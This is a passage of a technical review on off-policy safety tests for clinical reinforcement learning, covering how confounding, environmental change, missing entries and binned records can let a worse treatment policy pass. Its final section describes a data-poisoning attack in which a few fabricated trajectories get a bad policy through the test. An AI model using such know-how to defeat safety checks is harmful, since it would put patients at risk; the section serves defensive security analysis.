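*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens. With ordinary importance sampling, an estimated πb makes the method behave like one that predicts the outcome of each action and then corrects the predictions, which reduces the variance in large samples. That variance can fall further if the estimated πb depends on the patient's earlier states and actions, even when the true πb ignored them. But a longer history also increases the bias, which is not negligible in small samples. For another form of importance sampling, which reweights the frequencies of state-action pairs, a longer history increases the variance as well.

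This result does not restore the safety test's guarantee, for two reasons. First, it concerns the average squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but only overestimates lead the test to accept a bad policy. Second, if the analyst estimates πb from the safety data, every weight depends on every record, so the weighted returns are no longer independent and Hoeffding's proof does not apply.

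Estimating πb from the candidate-selection data avoids the dependence, but any error in the estimate becomes a fixed bias in the test. With 1,500 safety records, there are 375 candidate-selection records. In case B, an estimate of πb that is one standard error too low (about 0.18 instead of 0.2) raises the expected estimate for πe from 0.44 to about 0.47. That bias is tolerable for one decision and one kind of patient, but with hundreds of states and ten decisions, some states have few records and the errors multiply across decisions.

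Zhou and colleagues also assume that the true πb belongs to the family of policies the analyst fits. A simple formula fitted to complicated clinical judgement may violate this assumption, however large the dataset is. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) warn in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* that estimated probabilities may bias their own Seldonian method and lead to more violations of the safety constraint.

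### Causes that the file leaves out

Doctors also act on things they never record, such as how ill a patient looks. If such a factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, it is an unobserved confounder, and it can make the test's result wrong even when every entry is correct.

Suppose half the patients in case B are robust and half are frail. The doctors can see the difference, but the file doesn't record it. The high dose lowers everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and doctors give it mostly to robust patients.

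| | Robust patients | Frail patients | All patients in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share given the high dose | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| Success with the high dose | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| Success with the low dose | 90% | 30% | 54% |

The high dose would succeed in 40% of patients if everyone received it, and the low dose in 60%, as in the original case B. In the file, the high dose looks better because healthier patients received it. The expected estimate for πe is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.62, above the true 0.44. With about 6,700 safety records, the average Hoeffding bound reaches the required 0.56. Checking the log against the observed frequencies would not reveal this bias, because doctors did give the high dose to 20% of patients.

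If the file does record frailty, the analyst can use the correct probabilities, 0.36 for robust patients and 0.04 for frail ones, and the expected estimate returns to 0.44. The correction makes the test less precise, because a frail patient who received the high dose now has a weight of 20. With b = 20 instead of 4, the analyst needs 25 times as many records to get the same precision from Hoeffding's bound.

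A hospital might forbid the new policy to use such a variable, for example because it reveals a patient's social background. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) note that analysts commonly drop a variable the new policy can't use, and show that doing so generally makes the weights target the wrong quantity. The correct weight divides πe's probability, computed from only the permitted variables, by πb's probability, computed from everything in the log. In the frailty example, dropping the variable gives 0.62 and keeping it gives 0.44. Kim and colleagues also provide confidence intervals, but these are proven only for large samples, so a safety test based on them would be quasi-Seldonian.

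Confounding is much less of a problem when πb is a program that logs the probability of each choice as it makes it. The formula uses only that probability, not the reasons for it. In the example, a log with 0.36 or 0.04 beside each patient would be enough, even if it didn't record frailty. A calculator that draws its settings at random, like the one in the insulin simulations, can easily log the correct probability.

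The usual way to handle unrecorded causes is to assume a limit on their influence and calculate the worst case. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, applied this to sepsis. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded factors often affect the first decision about antibiotics. For instance, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis and treatment of sepsis, and it also worsens the patient's outlook.

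Their method limits the influence of hidden factors with a number, Γ. For two patients with identical records, the odds of receiving a treatment may differ by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ = 1, there is no confounding. If one patient has a 20% chance of the high dose, the other's chance can be as high as 27% when Γ = 1.5 and 56% when Γ = 5. In the frailty example, Γ is 13.5, so the doctors' choices depend very heavily on something missing from the file.

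Namkoong and colleagues show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of confounded decisions. Over ten decisions, a factor of 1.5 can compound to about 58. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports their simulations of sepsis treatment and of therapy for autistic children. The method could still show that one policy was better than another with Γ above 5 when hidden factors affected only one decision, but the bounds stopped being informative at a Γ of about 1.5 when those factors affected every decision.

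Namkoong and colleagues defend the one-decision assumption for sepsis by arguing that, after the first antibiotics, a trained team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. The assumption is weaker where doctors keep adjusting a treatment by eye, and in those cases a fairly small hidden influence is enough to make the evaluation useless.

A safety test could incorporate Γ by requiring the worst-case lower bound to exceed J(πb). *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar rule, which allows a policy to be used only when its lower bound exceeds a threshold. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the tightest bounds the data can support for processes with no fixed end. A user can choose δ freely because it expresses a tolerance for risk, but Γ is a claim about how doctors behaved, and the guarantee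 fails if Γ is too small. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes the choice of a closely related parameter as unresolved and tries two ways of calibrating it, one of which uses the influence of recorded variables as a guide. According to the paper, the user may still need expert knowledge of the application.

When the range of possible values is wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation until new data resolve the confounding. The most direct way to get such data is to have a program choose at random among acceptable treatments for a period and log the probabilities.

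### Accurate records of a changed environment

A file can be accurate and free of confounding but out of date. Suppose the high dose is of an antibiotic whose success rate falls steadily from 90% to 30% over the year of data collection as bacteria become resistant. The low dose is of a different drug, whose success rate stays at 40%. The average success rates in the file are 60% and 40%, as in case A, and a large enough file passes the test. By the end of the year, however, πe succeeds 32% of the time and πb 38%.

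Thomas and colleagues stated in 2015 that their guarantees are only approximate if the process that produces states and rewards changes over time. They added that the t-test's assumption of a normally distributed average may then be minor compared with the assumption that this process stays fixed. An exact bound could then offer little more real protection than a quasi-Seldonian one. They also mentioned that advertising policies are commonly retrained every day.

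No algorithm can give a guarantee if the environment can change arbitrarily. Chandak and colleagues first considered limiting how much the environment may change between episodes, but this limit was not enough. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a change of 0.01 in the transition probabilities can move a policy's performance by up to 3.8 points per episode, on a scale from −20 to 20. They therefore assumed instead that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend.

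The SPIN algorithm uses importance weights to estimate how the candidate policy would have performed in each past episode. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to forecast future performance. To measure the uncertainty, it randomly flips the signs of the differences between the estimates and the curve to create many alternative histories, then repeats the forecast for each. It does the same for the current policy, whose future performance is also unknown, and splits the permitted error equally between the two policies' bounds.

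Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with a similar test that ignores change. They used a simulated recommender system whose user's interests vary with the seasons, aimed for an error rate of 5%, and averaged the results over 1,000 settings of each algorithm.

| Speed of change | Violations, ordinary test | Violations, SPIN | Improvement, ordinary test | Improvement, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
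| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The ordinary test failed most often when change was slowest. Fast change made its estimates vary so much that it seldom reached the confidence level required to update the policy, while slow change let it reach that level for policies that were about to become worse. Gradual change is therefore no reason to dismiss the problem. SPIN did much better, though its failure rate exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds, and it produced smaller gains than the ordinary test when nothing changed.

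In a second simulation, a diabetic patient's sensitivity to insulin varied over time. SPIN also kept its failure rate near the target there, even though the performance trends could violate its smoothness assumption. SPIN's proof holds only as the number of episodes grows without limit. It doesn't cover sudden jumps, such as those from replacing a sensor, or changes that the policy's own actions cause. Thomas's page lists a 2022 paper with Chandak on environments whose changes depend on past actions.

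If the user can bound the total change, a simple margin may be enough. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) assumes that the cumulative distribution of returns after deployment differs from the one before by at most ε at any point, and widens its confidence band accordingly. For returns between 0 and 1, average performance can then fall by at most ε. In case A, the average Hoeffding bound reaches 0.44 at about 1,665 safety records, and subtracting ε = 0.05 raises that number to about 4,900. If ε is 0.12 or more, πe can't be expected to pass with any amount of data. As with Γ, the user can't tell from the old records whether ε is large enough.

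### When the population changes

Fairness guarantees can fail for a similar reason. Suppose a model predicts success for 50% of male applicants at every age, 60% of younger women and 40% of older women. If half of all applicants are older, the rates for men and women are equal. If the share of older applicants then rises to 90%, the rate for women falls to 42%, eight percentage points below the rate for men, although the model has not changed.

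This is a demographic shift, in which the proportions of groups change but the people within each group stay the same. Giguere and colleagues (2022) developed Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms, to keep fairness constraints satisfied after such a shift. *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, a reproduction study by Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, reports the original paper's claim that Shifty does this with high confidence and, given enough training data, without reducing the model's performance.

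Many newer guarantees still require the old and new populations to match. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) transforms personal data so that any later model trained on them should treat groups similarly. Its guarantee allows the distribution of outcomes to change. But the proof assumes independent samples from one distribution, and the paper leaves shifts in personal characteristics or group membership to future work.

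*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines fairness as stability under changes in the mix of groups. Its guarantees hold over a range of mixes, so the user doesn't need to know which mix will occur. In the example above, such a guarantee would help only if its range included a population in which 90% of applicants are older.

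## What missing entries do

The guarantee also requires that no entries are missing from the file. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* lists missing entries among the faults that existing safe algorithms assume do not occur. The safety test estimates J(πe) from an average over πb's trajectories, so even if every remaining entry is correct, the estimate can be wrong when the remaining trajectories are not typical of πb.

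### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing entries by what determines the chance that an entry is missing. If that chance doesn't depend on the patient, the treatment or the outcome, the entry is "missing completely at random", as when a server crash wipes out a random tenth of the days in a log. If the chance depends only on recorded facts, the entry is "missing at random". For example, a clinic might follow up high-dose patients more carefully, so that low-dose outcomes are missing more often, but at each dose successes and failures are equally likely to be missing. If the chance depends on the missing value itself, the entry is "missing not at random", or informative, as when a diabetic patient stops taking readings on the worst days.

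Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, illustrate informative missingness with film ratings. If viewers rate only the films they enjoy, comedy and horror can both receive only five-star ratings, and a recommender system may estimate that everyone likes both equally. Wang and colleagues also point out that no one can tell from the observed data alone whether missingness is informative, because checking would require the missing values. The user has to judge from knowledge of how the records were produced.

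### Deleting incomplete trajectories

The simplest response to gaps is to delete every trajectory that has one. If entries are missing completely at random, the guarantee still holds, because the remaining trajectories are still a random sample from πb. Deletion only reduces the amount of data. In case A of the two-dose example, where the high dose is better, the average Hoeffding bound reaches the required level at about 1,665 safety records. If 5% of records are lost, the clinic has to treat about 1,750 patients to have that many left.

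Entries missing at random are more dangerous than the name suggests. In case B, where the high dose is worse, 1,000 patients include 200 on the high dose (80 successes) and 800 on the low dose (480 successes). Suppose half of the low-dose outcomes are missing, regardless of the result. After deletion, 600 records remain, and the ordinary importance sampling (IS) estimate for πe is

(80 × 4 + 240 × 0.25) / 600 ≈ 0.63

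The new policy's true value is 0.44. The same records give an estimate of 0.53 for πb, so with about 2,400 remaining records a typical file passes the test and the worse policy replaces the better one. The weights are wrong for this file because they are based on 20% of patients receiving the high dose, but a third of the remaining patients received it. Counting each remaining low-dose record twice corrects the estimates to the true values, 0.44 for the new policy and 0.56 for πb. Deletion is safe in this situation only if the analyst corrects for the recorded facts that explain why entries are missing.

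Wang and colleagues prove that an uncorrected estimator converges to the right value when entries are missing at random. Their estimator learns the value of each action in each state from single steps and keeps every observed step of an incomplete trajectory, so the proof does not justify deleting whole trajectories before an importance sampling test.

If missingness is informative, even comparing patients with the same recorded facts doesn't help, because patients whose records remain had systematically better or worse outcomes than those whose records are missing. For example, if staff in case B lose three quarters of the records of failed high-dose treatments, the remaining high-dose records have better outcomes on average than the full set.

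| | Treated | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| High dose, success | 80 | 80 |
| High dose, failure | 120 | 30 |
| Low dose, success | 480 | 480 |
| Low dose, failure | 320 | 320 |
| Total | 1,000 | 910 |

The high dose now appears to succeed 73% of the time instead of 40%. Weighted importance sampling (WIS), which divides by the sum of the weights, gives

(80 × 4 + 480 × 0.25) / (110 × 4 + 800 × 0.25) = 440 / 640 ≈ 0.69

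The remaining returns give πb an estimated performance of 560/910, or about 0.62. With 1,500 treated patients, a test that combines WIS with a normal approximation would accept πe about nine times in ten, even though πe's true performance is 0.44 and πb's is 0.56.

Ordinary IS divides the same 440 by the 910 remaining records, which gives about 0.48, and the test still rejects πe. The missing records are all failures with a return of 0, so losing them changes only the denominators of the two estimates. The IS denominator, the number of records, falls by 9%, while the WIS denominator, the total weight, falls by 36% because each of the 90 missing records has a weight of 4. WIS ranks πe above πb once more than about 56% of the failed high-dose records are missing, which is less than 7% of the file.

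However, ordinary IS is not safe in general. It rejected πe because the missing records were failures. Suppose instead that low-dose patients who recover quickly go home before anyone records the outcome, and three quarters of the low-dose successes are missing. The IS estimate for πe is then 0.55, while the estimate for πb from the remaining returns is only 0.31. With the 640 remaining records, Hoeffding's bound for πe averages 0.35, which is above the πb estimate, so a typical file passes.

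### Which entry is missing

The effect of a gap also depends on whether it affects the importance weight, the return or both.

| Missing entry | Effect on the weight | Effect on the return | Filling that keeps a lower bound valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward | None | One term unknown | The lowest possible reward |
| A state reading that πb used | One factor unknown, unless the log has both policies' probabilities | None, if the reward is recorded separately | A factor of zero |
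| An action | One factor unknown | None | The smallest factor that any action could give |
| The end of an episode | All later factors unknown | All later terms unknown | The lowest possible reward for every later step, with per-decision weights |
| A whole patient | No weight | No return | A weighted return of zero, if the patient is known to exist |

A missing reward is harmless to a lower bound only if the software fills the gap with the lowest reward, but many programs treat a blank as zero. In the insulin simulations, zero is the best possible score, so a patient who measures nothing all night would receive a perfect score. Similarly, if a user scores harmful days as −1 and all other days as 0, a missing day filled with zero would count as harmless.

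Some missing states are accurate records. If the calculator had no glucose reading when it chose a dose, then "no reading" was the state it used, and the weight is correct if the log records that state. Filling in a plausible number later can make the weight wrong.

When an action is missing, its weight can be very uncertain. In the two-dose example, it could be either 4 or 0.25. Giving every success with an unknown dose the smaller weight, 0.25, keeps the lower bound valid.

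An episode that ends early can distort both the importance weight and the return it multiplies. In the ten-dose treatment, a patient who leaves after five high doses has a weight of 4⁵, or 1,024. If the other five doses would have been low, the full weight would have been 1. Treating the partial record as complete and scoring the patient as a success therefore adds 1,024 to the total instead of 1. Per-decision importance sampling avoids this because it weights each reward only by the decisions before it.

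The return can also mislead when bad outcomes shorten the record. Wang and colleagues show that sepsis patients who died had shorter trajectories and higher scores on the SOFA scale, which measures organ failure. If every hour of illness brings a penalty, a patient who dies on the second day can collect fewer penalties than one who slowly recovers.

A patient missing from the data leaves no visible gap, so an analyst can discover the loss only from another source, such as a hospital's admission register.

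### Carrying values forward and imputing them

Analysts who don't want to delete data often repeat the last recorded value until a new one appears. This assumes the value didn't change in between. If a patient's last reading before bed was 120 mg/dL and blood sugar then fell to 68, the true penalty is about one point per minute, but the penalty calculated from the file is about 0.05. The method fails worst when people skip readings because they feel unwell.

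Imputation replaces a missing value with a prediction based on similar records. In case B, suppose the file still lists the 90 high-dose patients whose outcomes are missing. An analyst who fills each gap with the observed high-dose success rate of 73% gets

0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.60 ≈ 0.70

as the IS estimate for πe, and about 0.63 for πb. After deletion, ordinary IS rejected the worse policy, but after imputation, it ranks the worse policy first. Imputation also makes the file look larger than it is, because the bound treats 90 predictions as 90 observations.

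Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, found the same problem in simulations. They made low rewards more likely to be missing and varied the share of missing rewards from about 20% to 80%. An estimator that imputed the missing rewards from the observed ones amplified the bias.

### Weighting by the chance of being observed

Inverse-probability weighting uses only the observed records and weights each by the inverse of its probability of being observed. In case B, the clinic kept a quarter of the failed high-dose records, so each of the remaining 30 counts four times. This restores the original count of 120, and WIS again gives 0.44. The correction is exact here because the example supplies the correct probability. In practice, the analyst has to estimate that probability without seeing the missing outcomes.

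Wang and colleagues estimate it with a "shadow variable", a recorded quantity that helps to predict the outcome but has no further influence on whether the entry is missing once the outcome and the other recorded facts are known. They apply the method to patients who leave partway through treatment and never return. For sepsis, their shadow variable is the patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness. This choice relies on medical judgement, because the data can't confirm that the earlier score has no separate influence on discharge.

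Their simulation tested 95% confidence intervals on 250 generated data sets for each setting. Patients with higher rewards were more likely to leave, so uncorrected estimates were about 0.6 too low. The uncorrected intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 trajectories of ten steps, but only 82% of the time with 1,000, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. The reweighted intervals contained it 93% to 98% of the time. A safety test based on these low estimates would be too cautious if the required performance were known from another source. If patients with low rewards left instead, the bias would make the test more likely to accept unsafe policies.

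The reweighted intervals are proven valid only in the limit of infinite data, so a safety test that used them would be quasi-Seldonian. The test would also depend on the dropout model and the shadow variable.

Wei and colleagues consider cases where only rewards are missing, for instance because a patient skips a questionnaire while the hospital still records laboratory results. Their method uses the next state as the shadow variable and does not model the chance of being observed. From the observed cases, it learns a "bridge function" of the state, action and next state, whose average for any true reward equals that reward. If the next state does not separately affect whether the reward is recorded, the same function also works where the reward is missing. In the simulations, this method had the smallest error at every level of missingness.

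Their paper does prove an error bound for finite samples. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the error is at most a constant times

K × τ × T² × √ln(c₁T/ζ) × n^(−α/(2α+1)) × ln(n)

T is the number of steps, and α describes how smooth the relevant functions are. K grows with the difference between the two policies, and τ measures how hard it is to recover rewards from next states. When α = 1, the main term is inversely proportional to the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many trajectories, compared with four times as many for Hoeffding's bound.

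No safety test could use this bound as it stands, because the paper does not give a value for the leading constant or c₁, and τ depends on unknown features of the environment. The proof also requires πe to become more like πb as treatment goes on, so at late steps πe can make any action only slightly more likely than πb does. This rules out many policies a user might want to test.

### Filling with the worst case

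A safety test needs only a lower bound, so it can use a much simpler repair. It keeps every trajectory and sets each missing return to 0, the lowest possible value. Because the weights are never negative, the average after filling can't exceed the average of the complete data, whatever caused the gaps. Hoeffding's bound on the filled data is therefore valid whenever the bound on the complete data would be.

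Wang and colleagues criticise the related practice of assigning a large penalty to missing data, because the estimate then depends on the size of the penalty. The objection is fair if the aim is accuracy, but underestimating πe does not make the test unsafe. Of the usual repairs, only worst-case filling keeps the guarantee without assuming anything about why entries are missing. It still requires known limits on the return, correct weights and a list of every patient.

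Suppose 5% of returns in case A are missing, spread evenly over doses and outcomes. Filling them with 0 lowers the average estimate for πe from 0.56 to 0.532. With 1,500 records, the average Hoeffding bound is then 0.532 − 0.126 = 0.406. Complete data would give 0.434, and the requirement is 0.44. With the zeros included, the average bound reaches the requirement at about 2,830 records.

If the test also has to estimate J(πb) from the incomplete file, it must fill the missing returns with 1 for that estimate, since a high estimate makes the test harder to pass. This raises the average estimate for πb to 0.468. But filling the missing returns separately for each policy's estimate is too pessimistic, because the same patient can't have both failed and succeeded. A better method estimates the difference between the policies directly. Each record contributes (w − 1) × R, and the test fills a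 missing R with 0 if w is above 1 and with 1 if w is below 1.

| Treatment of missing returns in case A | Average estimated advantage of πe | Records at which the average bound passes | Missing share at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None missing, J(πb) known | 0.120 | 1,665 | – |
| 5% missing, J(πb) known | 0.092 | 2,830 | 21% |
| 5% missing, policies filled separately | 0.064 | 5,850 | 11% |
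| 5% missing, difference filled directly | 0.084 | 2,985 | 17% |

The separate method's 5,850 records is an underestimate, because it ignores sampling error in J(πb), which the direct method includes.

These figures depend on which entries are missing. If the missing 5% were all high-dose successes, each with a weighted return of 4, the estimate for πe would fall by 0.2, to 0.36, and the test would return NSF no matter how large the file was. With importance weights in the thousands, a few missing returns could have the same effect.

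In case B, worst-case filling gives the right answer. The 90 missing outcomes were all failures, so filling them with 0 returns the estimate for πe to 0.44. This works only if the file still shows that those 90 patients existed, because outcomes can't be filled in for patients whose whole records are gone.

### When the patient dies first

Sometimes an outcome is undefined, for example when a patient dies before a planned memory test. Filling the gap with the worst score treats death as equal to the worst possible memory. Whether that is appropriate is a value judgment, and a user who considers death worse needs a separate constraint on survival.

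In *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, Huang and Jiang (2026) instead measure the outcome only among people who would survive under either treatment. Nobody can identify these people, because each patient receives only one treatment. Huang and Jiang can still bound the group's average outcome if the records include the factors that determined who received which treatment and if the treatment never causes a death.

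Suppose 80% of patients survive without a treatment and 90% survive with it, and 60% of the treated survivors have a good outcome. Then 54% of all treated patients survive with a good outcome. Of all treated patients, 80% would have survived anyway and 10% were saved by the treatment. The saved patients could account for up to 10 of the 54 percentage points, so the good-outcome rate among those who would have survived anyway is between 44/80 and 54/80, or 55% and 67.5%.

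Huang and Jiang then search for a policy that minimizes worst-case regret relative to a benchmark policy without lowering the survival rate. This condition resembles a Seldonian constraint, but they prove only that the learned policy satisfies it as the data grow without limit. Their method covers a single decision. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) extends the survivor comparison to treatments with several stages, but its confidence intervals also rely on large samples.

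### The sepsis records

Researchers have tried to learn treatment policies from patient records most often in intensive care, where sepsis is the best-known case. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) describe their AI Clinician as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can make useful treatment recommendations from such records. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn that AI systems can reproduce bad practice if used improperly. Three of the seven people who wrote these guidelines, Komorowski, Faisal and Celi, had also worked on the AI Clinician.

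A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning In Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, questions whether the evaluations are informative. In its more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, the algorithms' measured performance varied significantly with the evaluation metric and with how researchers defined states, actions and rewards. The paper also criticises the field for leaving out simple baselines.

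Missing data add to these doubts. Wang and colleagues used the AI Clinician's criteria to select patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and followed them for up to 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. About 72% of the trajectories were incomplete because patients had left intensive care early or died. Wang and colleagues list several earlier studies that applied reinforcement learning to MIMIC-III and say that, as far as they know, none considered dropout. Worst-case filling would be of little use with so many gaps. If 72% of returns were missing in case A, the test would almost never accept the better policy.

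Wang and colleagues focused on early discharge, since few patients died within the 48 hours. Reweighting raised the estimated value of the clinicians' policy from 2.36 to 2.38, and that of a policy learned by a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the value of each action) from 4.46 to 4.54. Both changes are much smaller than the standard errors. Dropout may still have biased the estimates, because the true reasons for discharge are unknown and the reweighting may not have accounted for all of them.

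A test of the method against a known answer used 4,490 complete trajectories and simulated dropout by removing the ends of some, with healthier patients more likely to drop out.

| Policy | Complete records | After dropout, uncorrected | After dropout, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Deep Q-network | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Dueling deep Q-network | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
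| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Reweighting brought every estimate much closer to its value on the complete records. But a safety test depends on the difference between the estimates for the new policy and the clinicians' policy, and reweighting did not make that difference more accurate. The three learned policies' advantages were 0.11 to 0.15 too small without reweighting and 0.15 to 0.17 too large with it, which is the unsafe direction. The standard errors after dropout were between about 0.5 and 0.8, so these discrepancies could easily be chance.

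Wei and colleagues ran a similar check on 13,943 sepsis patients by hiding up to 80% of the recorded rewards. Their bridge method stayed closest to the estimate from the complete data. They excluded a method based on importance sampling because the policies overlapped too little for its estimates to be meaningful. The safety test may therefore have too little evidence for ten-step treatments like these, even when no entries are missing.

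### Irregular glucose readings

Hospital staff measure blood glucose at irregular times, but most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for regular time steps. Researchers usually handle this by "binning", or averaging the readings in each interval of, say, four hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning from healthcare records and found that 43 used data resampled in this way. Only three had tested their policies prospectively on people.

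Binning removes information from the records. If a patient has readings of 50 and 170 mg/dL within four hours, the binned file shows their average, 110, which is almost perfect. In records of intensive care patients on insulin infusions, Frost and colleagues found that binning hid many episodes of low and high blood sugar. When a nurse changed the insulin rate in response to a reading in the same interval, the binned file could also show the reading as a result of the change. This affected more than 70% of the readings that prompted a change.

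Frost and colleagues then measured the consequences with 30 virtual diabetic patients and three learning algorithms. Every policy learned from four-hour bins did worse than the policy that had generated the data. But when they evaluated policies learned from binned data on the same binned data, the predicted returns were 1.5 to 3 times as high as those the policies achieved. With the original irregular records, the predictions were reasonably accurate.

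The evaluation used fitted Q-evaluation, which learns to predict returns and does not include a safety test. An importance-sampling safety test would still be at risk, because it would take its states, actions and returns from the same altered file. Filling gaps with worst-case values could not repair the file, because binning leaves no record of which readings were lost to averaging.

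## How few fabricated records break the safety test

Faulty logs, dropout and binning distort data unintentionally. *Security Analysis of Safe & Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, NeurIPS 2020) examines how much harm someone could do deliberately. In its simulations, adding 49 false trajectories to 1,500 genuine ones got a worse policy through a safety test based on ordinary importance sampling (IS). With weighted importance sampling (WIS), one false trajectory was enough.

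### The attacker

The attacker adds k invented trajectories to the safety data to try to make the test accept a πe that is worse than πb. The attacker knows everything the test uses: both policies, J(πb), the weighting method, the confidence bound, δ and all the genuine records. An attacker could also push the estimate down so that a good policy fails, but Ozisik and Thomas exclude this case because it does not put a bad policy into use.

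Few hospitals face such an attacker, but the model is still useful because it lets the k corrupted records contain anything, including errors from a broken sensor or a misread note. If a test is safe against the most damaging k trajectories, it is also safe against k trajectories spoiled by accident. However, a test that fails after 49 carefully chosen records may remain safe despite hundreds of ordinary mistakes. The guarantee also covers only errors confined to k records, so if the log gives the wrong probability for every dose, k must equal the total number of records.

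Accidents usually alter records instead of adding them. Ozisik and Thomas treat altering k records as deleting k and then adding k, so after the deletion the attacker again only has to choose what to add. This leaves out the damage done by the deletion itself. In case B of the two-dose example, the candidate's true performance is 0.44 and the current policy's is 0.56. An attacker has to add about 110 false records to a file of 1,500, but needs to overwrite only about 93 if the overwritten records are failures. With very large importance weights, the two numbers are almost the same (49 added or 48 overwritten).

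### α-security

To compare tests, Ozisik and Thomas define a measure called α-security. A safety test is α-secure against k false trajectories if

Pr(confidence lower bound from the corrupted file ≥ J(πb) + α) < δ

for every possible choice of the k trajectories, given that πe is worse than πb. A smaller α means a more robust test.

The requirement in this formula is J(πb) + α, so a test described as "secure with α = 0.1" is not necessarily safe to use as it stands. If the user still compares the bound with J(πb), false records can get a bad policy approved. Only raising the requirement by α restores the guarantee, and this also makes good policies harder to approve. In case A, where the candidate is better, the average Hoeffding bound reaches the ordinary requirement at about 1,665 records. Protection against ten false records raises this number to about 2,300, and protection against fifty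 raises it to about 4,400, even if none of the records are false.

Every test is α-secure if α is infinite, because then nothing can pass, so the useful number is the smallest α for which the condition holds.

The definition also assumes that the test's error rate is below δ on clean data. WIS can't guarantee this, because its weighted returns aren't independent. Ozisik and Thomas therefore add a weaker condition, quasi-α-security, which requires that a corrupted file be no more likely to pass the raised requirement than a clean file is to pass the original one. A WIS test that meets this condition keeps whatever error rate it had before the attack.

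### How far false records can raise the bound

For Hoeffding's bound, Ozisik and Thomas prove that the following values of α are large enough:

IS: α = i* × [√(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k)) + k / (n + k)]

WIS: α = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k)) + k × i* / (imin + k × i*)

n is the number of genuine trajectories, i* is the largest importance weight that any trajectory could have, and imin is the smallest. The two square roots appear because false records enlarge the dataset, so the test subtracts a little less for sampling error. The last term in each formula is the amount by which the false records raise the estimate.

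The value of i* comes from the state and action with the largest ratio of πe's probability to πb's. If that ratio is above 1, the worst trajectory repeats that state and action at every step, so i* is the ratio raised to the power of the number of steps. In the two-dose example i* is 4, and with ten doses it is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

The proof first identifies the attacker's best move, which is to add k copies of a trajectory with weight i* and return 1, because both bounds go up with an added trajectory's weight and return. If no attack on any file can raise the bound by more than α, a corrupted file can pass the raised requirement only if the clean file would have passed the original one, and this happens with probability below δ. The largest possible rise depends on which files πb could produce, which nobody knows without knowing the environment. Ozisik and Thomas therefore assume the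 worst file, in which every genuine return is zero, so the resulting α is never too small, though it may be larger than necessary.

With n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give these values:

| Example | False records | α with IS | α with WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, i* = 4 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.94 |
| One decision, i* = 4 | 49 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Ten decisions, i* ≈ 1,000,000 | 1 | 710 | 1.00 |
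| Ten decisions, i* ≈ 1,000,000 | 49 | 33,700 | 1.00 |

The WIS value in the first row is far too pessimistic because the formula allows for a file in which every genuine trajectory but one has a weight of zero. In the two-dose example, every weight is at least 0.25, so 1,500 genuine records have a total weight of at least 375, and one false record with a weight of 4 can raise the WIS estimate by at most 0.011.

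Returns lie between 0 and 1, so an α of 1 or more makes the raised requirement impossible to meet. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether such values were pointless. Ozisik and Thomas replied that these values were the finding, because they show that an attacker could make the worst possible policy look like the best.

### Two simulated attacks

The first experiment used a three-by-three grid. A program starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 1, discounted by the time taken, when it reaches the bottom right. The second experiment used a Python version of an FDA-approved diabetes simulator with one virtual adult. Each policy draws CR from between 5 and 50 and CF from between 1 and 31, using triangular distributions, whose density rises to a peak and then falls, both in straight lines. Policies differ only in where they put the two peaks. Each record contains one pair of settings and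 the return that followed.

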